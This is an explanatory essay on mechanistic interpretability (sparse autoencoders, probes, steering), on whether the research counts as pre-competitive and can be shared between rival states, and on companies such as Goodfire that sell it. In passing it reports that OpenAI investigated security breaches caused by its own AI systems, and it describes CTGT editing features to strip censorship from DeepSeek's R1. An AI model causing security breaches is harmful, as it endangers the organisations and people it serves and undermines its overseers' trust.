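# Commercial interpretability research and the case for sharing it across borders

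## How do researchers read and change what happens inside a language model?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. For years most researchers treated it as pre-competitive, meaning that rival developers could share results without giving anyone an edge. That made it a natural subject for scientists from rival states to work on together. Since 2024 venture-funded companies have sold interpretability, AI developers have looked to it for a commercial advantage, and much of the costly infrastructure has stayed private. Whether sharing still makes sense depends a good deal on what the research produces, because a formula that anyone can copy is a very different asset from a monitoring tool that works on one company's model.

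Most of the work discussed here is mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, in which researchers look only at which outputs follow which inputs.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are numbers it computes from the weights and the text, so they change with every input. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which successive layers transform into a prediction. A neuron is one position in one of the lists inside a layer. Anyone who has the weights can see all of these numbers. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that researchers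 can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

The numbers are hard to interpret because many neurons don't seem to stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, describes one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, appear to be common. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model.

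So researchers turned to features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. One can picture an activation with 512 numbers as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, where each direction is a particular mixture of neurons. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if its strength predicts whether the concept is present and changing its strength changes the related behaviour.

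The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were rarely absent, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

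Packing features this way introduces errors, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) quantifies. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, reading off the first gives about 1.31 instead of 1, because the reading includes about 0.31 of the second (the cosine of 72 degrees). The network can tolerate the error as long as few features are active at the same time.

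The idea that large language models do this is less certain than its wide use might suggest. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results generalise, and mixed neurons can arise without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units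 as the learned features meant to replace them. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that many apparently mixed neurons have one main meaning, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation is a sum of a few features from a large set, researchers can try to find that set through dictionary learning. They most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that they train on a language model's activations while leaving the language model unchanged. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They ran the model over 40 million passages of text, sampled the activations at 250 tokens in each, and trained on about 8 billion of these samples. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with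 4,096 features most closely.

Take one activation x, a list of n numbers. The encoder converts it into a longer list f of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder first subtracts a baseline, b_d. It then multiplies by W_e, a grid of weights with one row per feature, which gives every feature a raw score for how well the activation matches its row. Adding b_e shifts the scores, and ReLU replaces each negative score with zero. Next the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

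x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths and puts the baseline back. The columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and baselines to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Bricken and colleagues average it over the n numbers, which only changes the scale of λ. The second term is the sum of all the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy activations by switching on many features, and individual features might not mean anything. Each column of W_d has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking the strengths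 and lengthening the columns to match, without making the features sparser.

An invented example with three numbers and four features shows the trade-off. Let x = (1.7, 2.1, 0.5), b_d = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and λ = 0.1, and let every entry of b_e be −0.05. Subtracting the baseline b_d from x leaves (1.2, 1.6, 0).

| Feature | Row of W_e | Score before b_e | Strength in f | Direction in W_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
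| French text | (1, −1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Legal wording | (−1.5, 1, 0) | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dates | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| French legal wording | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.95 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

Only the last feature is active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 1.95, adds the baseline and gets x̂ = (1.67, 2.06, 0.5). The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, so the loss is 0.1975. "French text" at 1.2 and "legal wording" at 1.6 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but with a penalty of 0.28, so the loss is lower with one specific feature than with two general ones.

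The example also shows two known faults of the method. The first is shrinkage, in which training settles on strengths that are slightly too low. A strength of exactly 2 would have given a perfect copy, but its loss is 0.2, slightly higher than the loss at 1.95. Barez and colleagues write that, because of shrinkage, the version above now serves mainly as a baseline. One newer design keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and another learns a separate threshold for each feature. The second fault is feature absorption. The "French text" feature does not activate on a French contract because the more specific feature replaces it there, so anyone who relied on the general feature to detect French would miss such cases.

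Training does not label features, so Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used another language model to do it. They showed it texts on which a feature was active, had it describe the feature, and then had it use that description to predict the feature's activity on new text. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some labels were poor. On average, the features still scored better than single neurons and other decompositions, though the lead was minimal in the last layer. A more direct check is to remove a feature and see how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed one that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely.

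### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect one property, such as an attempt at misuse. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, say a thousand requests for help with a crime and a thousand harmless prompts, runs the model on all of them, and saves the activations at one layer. In the simplest case, training then finds a list of weights w and a constant c such that w·x + c is positive for activations x from the first group and negative for those from the second. With w = (0.5, 1, −1) and c = −2, the activation in the example above scores 0.45, so the probe flags it.

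*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study how networks process information layer by layer, and found that the probes could separate the classes better in deeper layers. An even cruder method is to average a model's activations over many contexts involving cats and treat the result as the direction for "cat". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with an imaginary model of three neurons, for which the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35).

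A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features without labels, and people or other models must then work out what those features represent. A probe detects a single property that somebody has labelled. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries for exploring what a model represents, and probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known. Dictionaries are also much larger than probes. The dictionary of 4,096 features for a 512-neuron layer has about 4.2 million weights in its encoder and decoder, while a linear probe on the same layer has 513 parameters. Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, which does not prove that the model uses it.

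Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest method is to add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The weights don't change, so the model behaves normally again once the intervention stops.

### What the research produces

Interpretability research produces methods, software, trained artefacts and findings. Their commercial value depends on how easily their owner can keep others from using them.

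A published method is the hardest to keep exclusive, because anyone who has read the one-line loss function above can apply it to any model whose activations they can compute. Keeping the method secret might not have protected it for long either, because Cunningham and colleagues developed much the same technique independently of Bricken's team at Anthropic, and both groups published in the autumn of 2023.

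Interpretability software collects activations, trains dictionaries and displays the results. Its owner can give it away, as Cunningham and colleagues did, or charge for its use. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform that the company and its customers use to analyse models, change their behaviour and monitor them once deployed. Such software can serve many customers with different models, and a competitor who knows the methods still has to do the engineering.

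Trained artefacts, meaning dictionaries and probes, are much more specific to one model. A dictionary is made for one location in one model, so it is of little direct use to the owner of a different one. Even two dictionaries for the same location can differ. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. An artefact is therefore useful mostly to whoever runs that model, and for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the cost of training a dictionary is a further barrier. Some dictionaries are free, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and anyone can browse both on the website Neuronpedia.

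Findings are statements about what a particular model has learned or how it works. Goodfire says it discovered a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by the company Prima Mente. A finding like this could be worth more than the tools used to make it, but it can be passed on in a few sentences, and the recipient can act on it without access to the model.

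Researchers can read about a method or a finding without access to a model's weights, its trained parameters, but they need that access for nearly everything else. Training a dictionary or a probe, applying either to a new text, running the software on a model and checking someone else's finding all require activations, which only a holder of the weights can compute. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders who want to study a closed model depend on its developer. OpenAI researchers tested the k-highest-scores design on GPT-4, whose weights the company has not released, so other laboratories can copy the technique but cannot train a dictionary for GPT-4.

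## What is pre-competitive research, and why was interpretability counted as such?

In everyday use, "pre-competitive" means roughly "safe to share with competitors". The legal versions of the idea are stricter in some ways and looser in others, and these differences matter for interpretability.

### Two legal versions

When states founded the World Trade Organization in the mid-1990s, they listed subsidies that other members would ordinarily leave unchallenged. Governments could pay up to 75% of the cost of a company's industrial research, meaning a planned search for new knowledge that might be useful in products. They could pay up to 50% of the cost of "pre-competitive development activity", which meant turning research findings into a plan, blueprint or design, and building a first prototype that couldn't be used commercially. Routine changes to existing products didn't qualify. For a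 programme that spanned both stages, the limit was the average of the two, 62.5%. These limits didn't apply to fundamental research that universities carried out independently. The exemption expired at the end of 1999.

Pre-competitive work in this scheme falls between industrial research and a product that a company can sell, whereas people who call interpretability pre-competitive usually mean early-stage science. The rules also classified work only by its distance from the market, so a company could take the subsidy and build its prototype in secret, with no obligation to share anything with its rivals.

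In the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, the U.S. Congress reduced the antitrust risk for competing companies that do research together. The Act doesn't use the word "pre-competitive", but it lists the activities that a joint venture could include: theoretical analysis and experiments, basic engineering techniques, prototypes for demonstration, and the exchange of research information. Courts could no longer treat such a venture as automatically illegal and had to weigh its actual effects on competition. Partners who notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in time were liable only for the damage they had caused, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally recover.

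Congress excluded conduct closer to the market from the law's protection. Partners could not exchange prices or sales figures that the research didn't require, and they generally could not agree on what each would produce or sell. But they could run the venture "on a protected and proprietary basis", patent the results and license them. The law protected sharing among partners but gave outsiders no right to see their work. Congress later extended it to joint production, and it is now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*.

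According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, supporters of joint research ventures argue mainly that companies can together afford work that is too expensive for one alone and can combine different kinds of knowledge. Opponents reply that such ventures weaken the competition that innovation needs.

### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

Economists had already explained why companies might do too little research on their own. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research often proves useful far from the field where it began. A company can rarely use, patent or sell all of the results, so it earns less from the research than society gains, and spends less on it than would be best for society. Nelson expected companies with many different products to fund more basic research, because they are more likely to have a use for an unexpected result.

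In 1962 Kenneth Arrow added that knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on. Once it exists, it is most efficient to give it to everyone who can use it, but a company that expects to give its results away has little reason to pay for them. Selling knowledge is also difficult, because a buyer can't tell what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Both arguments depend on appropriability, the degree to which whoever produces knowledge can keep its benefits from others.

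Low appropriability can lead competitors to pool their work. Suppose that a project costs 10 and that its result, once everyone knows it, is worth 4 to each of five developers. The result is worth 20 in total, but a developer that paid for the project alone would lose 6. If all five split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. Now suppose that the science is the same but one developer could keep the result to itself. That developer would do better alone if exclusive use were worth more than 12, which is the project's cost of 10 plus the 2 it would gain from pooling.

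Developers won't necessarily pool their research even when each would gain from it. Each would prefer the other four to do the work, because it would then gain 4 without spending anything. So shared research usually needs an agreement, or money from a government or a charity.

### Terms that overlap with it

People do basic research to understand something, without a product in mind. Much of it has no competitive value, but a drug company that discovers how a disease works has a head start even if it wasn't looking for a drug. Open research is research whose results anyone can read. A company that publishes its best training methods is doing open research, but it is also giving away an advantage.

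In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Published knowledge comes close to this, but the results of a private consortium don't, although its members may well call their work pre-competitive.

Safety research aims to prevent harm, but it can also help sell a product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has improved both performance and safety. So even if interpretability is good for safety, it is not necessarily pre-competitive.

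### Four conditions

Neither the laws nor the economics provides a ready-made test of whether work in a field such as interpretability is pre-competitive. The four conditions below combine ideas from both, and others might draw the lines elsewhere.

1. The results do not distinguish products. A customer who is choosing between two competitors would not choose differently because one of them had the result.
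2. Each party gains more from pooled work than from exclusive work.
3. The work needs no access to secret assets, such as the weights of a closed model.
4. The researchers do in fact publish their results.

The condition on products reflects the trade rules' concern with commercial use, and the condition on pooling comes from Nelson and Arrow. The requirements on secrecy and publication go further than US law. Congress expected partners to bring proprietary information into a joint venture and let them agree on restrictions to prevent its misuse. Such agreements work when a court can enforce them, but scientists in rival states can't count on that, so they can rely only on work that exposes no secrets and on results that everyone can read.

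Two contrasting examples, a shared measurement standard and a training recipe, show how the conditions work. The standard could be an agreed way to report how often a model complies with dangerous requests. The recipe is the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the many settings that produce a capable model.

| Condition | Measurement standard | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Results do not distinguish products | Holds, because every developer reports on the same scale | Fails, because a better recipe makes a better or cheaper model |
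| Pooled work pays more than exclusive work | Holds, because a scale that only one developer uses allows no comparisons | Fails for as long as rivals cannot work out the recipe themselves |
| No access to secret assets | Holds, because each developer can measure its own model | Mostly fails, because a full-scale test takes a developer's own data and computing power |
| Researchers publish | Holds, because a secret standard is useless | Varies between developers |

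The standard isn't perfectly neutral, since a developer whose models do well on one measure has a reason to argue for that measure. Publishing a recipe isn't enough to make it pre-competitive. A developer might publish its recipe to attract users or recruit researchers, and its rivals could then use it to build better products.

### Interpretability against the conditions

Interpretability in 2023 fit the label "pre-competitive" well, though not perfectly. Much of its best-known work explained toy networks and small language models, such as the one-layer model that Bricken's team analyzed, and customers seem unlikely to have chosen a chatbot on that basis. The field also had far more open problems than solutions, so a company stood to gain more from building on a rival's discovery than it lost by falling behind.

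Researchers, including both groups behind the sparse autoencoder, also published their work, and they continued to do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) publicly sets out the field's unsolved problems. Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete for the same customers, wrote it with researchers from universities and nonprofits.

The case for treating interpretability as pre-competitive was weak from the start where research required access to secret assets, because work on a closed model depends on its developer. Interpretability was therefore most clearly pre-competitive when researchers studied the models that mattered least commercially.

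Customers were also never certain to stay indifferent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that opaque models are poorly suited to assessments in which the law requires an explanation of each decision. A developer that could supply such explanations would have something to sell that its rivals lacked. Amodei also notes that interpretability has begun to help scientists understand the patterns that models find in DNA and protein data, which could matter to other buyers.

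### From rival companies to rival states

Going from companies to states takes several further steps. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Interpretability results give no developer an advantage over another.
2. What gives no developer an advantage gives no state an advantage either.
3. Every state would gain if people understood AI models better, because a failure in one country can harm others.
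4. Scientists from rival states can do the work together without revealing commercial or military secrets.
5. Rival states can therefore cooperate on interpretability at little cost to any of them.

The move from developers to states is the easiest to overlook. Two equally advanced companies that share a result stay equal, but if one state is ahead and shares what it already knows, only the other state advances. Bucknall and colleagues treat this as a risk in its own right. States also care about military uses, which have little to do with competition for chatbot customers.

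The point about harm across borders is more convincing. It gives every state a reason to want the research done, but not a reason to do its share, because each state, like each of the five developers above, would like the others to pay. The claim about secrets is plausible for open-weight models and much less so for closed ones.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) clearly states the general argument, but not the specific claim about interpretability. A committee prepared it for a conference that April. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, as well as Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on the draft. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers at the Chinese Academy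 of Sciences.

Their term is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. "Certain safety advances offer minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest", they write, and they compare this to Boeing and Airbus's collaboration on aviation safety. They argue that no company or country benefits from AI incidents, because the incidents would harm everyone.

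The comparison with aircraft makers supports some kinds of sharing better than others. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying with anyone, so both manufacturers gain when either learns from it. But they share safety information without having to hand over the designs and tools that make their aircraft better. Interpretability research could resemble either the safety information or the tools. A report that a certain kind of model hides its errors resembles accident data, whereas software that finds and fixes the errors is closer to an engineering tool.

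The document doesn't apply the argument to interpretability by name. Its examples of mutual interest include risk thresholds, shared records of serious incidents and some tests for dangerous capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability appears elsewhere as a research priority, but isn't labelled as an area of mutual interest. This omission proves little, because the document states that it doesn't mark every example.

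The document uses "verification" in two senses, which makes one of its examples easy to misread. It places interpretability in a chapter called "Verification", and it also lists "certain verification mechanisms" as promising for cooperation. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for that list, and they use verification to mean ways of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer has used or whether a state is keeping to an agreement. Interpretability is not among the four areas of cooperation they assess.

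The same ambiguity affects the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial, or "Track II", meetings between experts from different states. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Western and Chinese scientists at the Venice meeting singled out verification as a possible area for joint research. Interpretability might one day help with such verification, for example by showing whether a model has some forbidden ability. But scientists can support research on verification without claiming that interpretability gives nobody an advantage.

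A year later, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues kept the general argument but qualified it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They write that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Contributors this time came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The new edition makes a specific case for sharing filters that remove child abuse material or bioweapon protocols from training data, since they are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from having such content.

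It contains no comparable reasoning about mechanistic interpretability. Casper and colleagues instead doubt that the field adds much practical value beyond simpler methods. If they are right, companies lose little by sharing the research, but there is also less reason to share it. If interpretability becomes useful enough to justify an international programme, companies may want to keep their work private.

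The premise that interpretability is pre-competitive seems to have been more of an assumption than a conclusion. These documents argue that rivals can share *some* safety research, and interpretability looked like an obvious case because the field was in the habit of publishing.

### The objection that it was always dual-use

Even before companies began to sell interpretability, some people who cared about AI safety doubted that it was harmless to share. They worried that research meant to make models safer could also make them more capable, because understanding why a model works may help someone build a better one.

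*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an April 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes how foundational findings could lead to a better understanding of neural networks, which would then suggest new ways to improve them. It argues that no general rule for publishing works, and that researchers should compare how much a particular result would help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, with how much it would advance capabilities.

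*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a slightly earlier essay, supports interpretability research but goes further in urging researchers to keep it closed if their understanding could significantly advance the most capable models. It concedes that secrecy hinders the research, and proposes a compromise in which people from different organisations commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities, then share freely with one another.

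One commenter on the publishing essay replied that interpretability doesn't call for general caution. The commenter agreed that researchers should hold back a result if they strongly suspect that it advances capabilities, but thought this applied to all research and doubted that interpretability was particularly likely to advance capabilities. The commenter contrasted it with nuclear fission, where physicists had a specific reason to think that their results could lead to a bomb.

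Another participant doubted this, arguing that anyone trying to build very powerful AI as fast as possible would do a good deal of interpretability research and want to hire the field's leading people. Elsewhere, someone suggested that interpretability would steer developers towards models that are easier to understand, which would help safety even if it also sped up progress. The reply was that a system built from understandable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole.

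The participants had little to measure. One guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of progress in AI capabilities by about 10%, and that this might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. Such numbers are useful mainly for showing how much the writer thought was at stake.

This debate was about danger, but it also bears on competition. If understanding a model helps a developer improve it, interpretability results can distinguish one company's products from another's, so the research fails that condition for being pre-competitive, whatever the researchers intended. The reply only weakens this objection, because interpretability might be no more useful than other research for building better models and still be useful enough for a company to want it before its competitors.

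The proposed network would also be hard to extend across borders. Its members would have to trust one another not to use the results to build more capable models, and rival states have the least reason to do so. It would matter little to a scientist outside the network whether colleagues had withheld a result for safety or for profit.

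## Who sells interpretability, and who pays for it?

The forum debate about publishing did not settle whether a company would want interpretability results before its competitors had them. Investors have been betting that those results have commercial value since at least August 2024, when the San Francisco company Goodfire announced its first funding. Goodfire has since raised $207 million and is the best-documented seller of interpretability. Several other companies offer related products, a few nonprofits give similar tools away, and the large AI developers fund their own research.

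### Goodfire's funding

Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, previously founded a recruiting company, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. The firm is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose, in this case advancing humanity's understanding of AI systems.

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 in a seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Its pitch was partly about safety and partly about cost. The company told developers that its tools would let them find and correct faults inside a model, which could spare them expensive retraining and much trial and error with prompts.

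In April 2025 Goodfire raised another $50 million. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and lists Anthropic among the others. This was Anthropic's first investment in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the US news outlet The Information, puts Anthropic's contribution at $1 million. That is 2% of the round, so Goodfire probably valued Anthropic's name more than its money.

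The largest round followed on 5 February 2026, when Goodfire announced $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic isn't named this time, although the list of investors ends with "and others".

| Date | Event | Sum | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed round | $7 million | Company statement |
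| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Company statement |
| 2025 | Anthropic's investment | $1 million | Press report |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation | Company statement |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI executive's proposal to buy Goodfire | More than $5 billion | Unnamed people in a press report |

These are large sums for a field that recently consisted mostly of academics, nonprofits and small teams inside AI companies, but they are small for the AI industry. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so every two or three days Anthropic took in as much as Goodfire has raised in its history.

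### From a public interface to tailored work

Goodfire's first well-known product was Ember, an interface that let customers' software examine and steer a language model running on Goodfire's servers. Longterm Wiki dates the launch to December 2024 and lists Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, among the models Ember supported. Customers could see which features were active on a text, then strengthen or weaken some of them to change the model's answers.

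In January 2025 Goodfire open-sourced sparse autoencoders for the same model, so a competent team could download both and do much of the work without Ember. But the model has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip can hold. Ember was more convenient for customers who didn't want to set up a multi-chip system themselves.

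Goodfire called Ember "universal" and "model-agnostic". That can be true of the software, but somebody has to train a new dictionary whenever a customer brings a different model, so the business is closer to custom engineering than to selling a finished program.

By February 2026, Goodfire was calling the platform it shares with customers a "model design environment". The company says it engages "deeply and selectively", and it was looking for only a few partners who wanted custom models.

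Goodfire's emphasis also moved from steering finished models towards training. The company says it is putting more effort into showing developers what a model learns from its data and into correcting specific behaviours during training. In June 2026 it published research on predicting, before training starts, what a dataset will teach a model. If a developer can use such a tool to build a better model, the tool is worth more than one that steers a finished model, and the developer has more reason to keep the results to itself.

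Goodfire reportedly released Silico, a tool for developers, on 30 April 2026, and in October it began to offer monitoring for hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Monitoring was already part of its sales pitch. In an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, Goodfire staff discussed safety filters that check individual tokens as a model runs and probes that add almost no delay to its answers.

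Goodfire also obtained a SOC 2 Type II certification in May 2026, which requires an outside auditor to check that a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The audit does not assess how well interpretability works. Large companies often require the certification before they let a supplier handle sensitive data, so Goodfire had evidently decided to sell to such companies.

### Customers, partners and missing figures

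Goodfire names many organisations that it works with, but usually calls them partners or collaborators, and a partner doesn't necessarily pay.

The Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit, was one of the earliest. Its co-founder Patrick Hsu said that Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA. Microsoft appears in the Series B announcement as a partner, with no description of the work. In July 2025 Goodfire announced a materials science partnership with the company Radical AI.

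The Mayo Clinic, a large nonprofit hospital group, joined Goodfire in September 2025 to study models trained on genetic data. Goodfire disclosed in the announcement that Mayo "has a financial interest in the technology" and would spend any revenue on its nonprofit work. Mayo may therefore receive money from Goodfire's business, whether or not it also pays for the research. Because Mayo could profit from the technology, its judgment of the technology's value is also less independent.

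There is less evidence of paying customers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente, whose model provided the Alzheimer's finding, one of Goodfire's first customers, but Goodfire calls it a partner. An automated summary of an interview on the website Summify mentions a Japanese e-commerce company that uses Goodfire's techniques to monitor its language models. Of these arrangements, this one looks most like an ordinary sale, because the company uses interpretability to run a service, not to take part in a research project. It also shows that Goodfire's market already extends beyond the United States.

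None of Goodfire's three funding announcements gives its revenue, prices or number of paying customers. Longterm Wiki reports that the number of tokens Ember processed had tripled every month since its launch. That would be 81-fold growth in four months, but new products often start with almost no usage, and free trials and paid contracts both use tokens.

Some of the praise for Goodfire comes from people close to it. In the seed announcement, Nick Cammarata, described as a leading researcher formerly at OpenAI, said the Goodfire team was the best one to bring interpretability into practical use. By May 2025 he was co-writing posts for Goodfire's blog, and he now works there. The Series A announcement quoted two of the investors in the round. Such endorsements are normal in fundraising and may well be right, but they can't replace sales figures.

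### The talks with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, published on 17 November 2026.

According to IT之家's summary of that report, people familiar with the talks said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two sides never agreed on a purchase. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

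IT之家 does not name a source for the price or the reason. The proposal may have been a serious bid or an early suggestion, and a company that expects to raise money again benefits from a story that it turned down $5 billion. The cooperation that followed is better supported, because both companies announced it. On the day the report appeared, OpenAI said it would give researchers from Goodfire and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems.

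If the reported reason is right, it is evidence about the economics of interpretability. Suppose Goodfire expects to earn lifetime profits of $1.5 billion from each of four developers. Staying independent is then worth $6 billion to Goodfire's owners, so they should refuse an offer of $5 billion. A developer would offer enough only if it valued owning Goodfire at more than $6 billion, perhaps because its rivals would lose access.

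If a developer bought Goodfire, competitors would probably stop using it, even if the new owner let it go on serving them. Goodfire needs a model's activations to do its work, and to work on training it may also need to see the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Few companies would show those to a subsidiary of their main rival. Much of Goodfire's value to the industry as a whole therefore depends on its neutrality, which a sale to OpenAI would have damaged.

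A supplier that sells to everyone can't give any one customer a lasting lead over the others. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the same monitoring platform, it wouldn't distinguish their products. In that respect, Goodfire's choice was closer to the pre-competitive ideal than a sale would have been. It still falls short of that ideal because Goodfire can decide whom to serve and what to charge, and a developer that can't buy the tools would be at a disadvantage. Customers may also keep what they learn about their own models secret.

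### Other companies and the nonprofits

Other companies that sell interpretability, or products based on it, have quite different ideas of what customers are paying for. The funding figures below are from early rounds the companies announced, and some may have raised more since.

| Company | Early funding | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $7 million (2024) | Tools and tailored work for studying, training and monitoring other organisations' models |
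| Guide Labs | About $9 million (2024) | Language models whose design lets users trace an output to concepts and training data |
| CTGT | About $7 million (2025) | Changes to a model's internal features, meant to correct unwanted behaviour without retraining |
| Martian | $9 million (2023) | A router that predicts which model will handle a request best and sends the request there |

Goodfire began with no more money than the others. Its customers keep their existing models and pay for help understanding them, while Guide Labs' customers have to adopt a new kind of model. In early 2026 Guide Labs released the weights of one with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of the time. If people come to prefer such models, interpretability will be a selling point of the model itself, and the condition that results don't distinguish products will clearly not hold.

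Martian's customers pay for cheaper or better answers and may never look at a model's internal computations. The company presents its research on models as a way to predict which model will provide those answers. Interpretability can therefore have commercial value even for buyers who have no interest in it.

CTGT, an American company like the others in the table, demonstrated its method in 2025 by removing political censorship from a version of R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's help or permission. A company can thus build a product on a model from a rival country without any cooperation between the two.

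European companies have also sold or developed such tools. In 2023 the German developer Aleph Alpha offered customers a function that showed which parts of a text a model's answer depended on. The function weakened the model's attention to one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became. Leap Labs, in London, started with software for interpreting models and later turned to finding patterns in scientific data, much as Goodfire added biology to its business.

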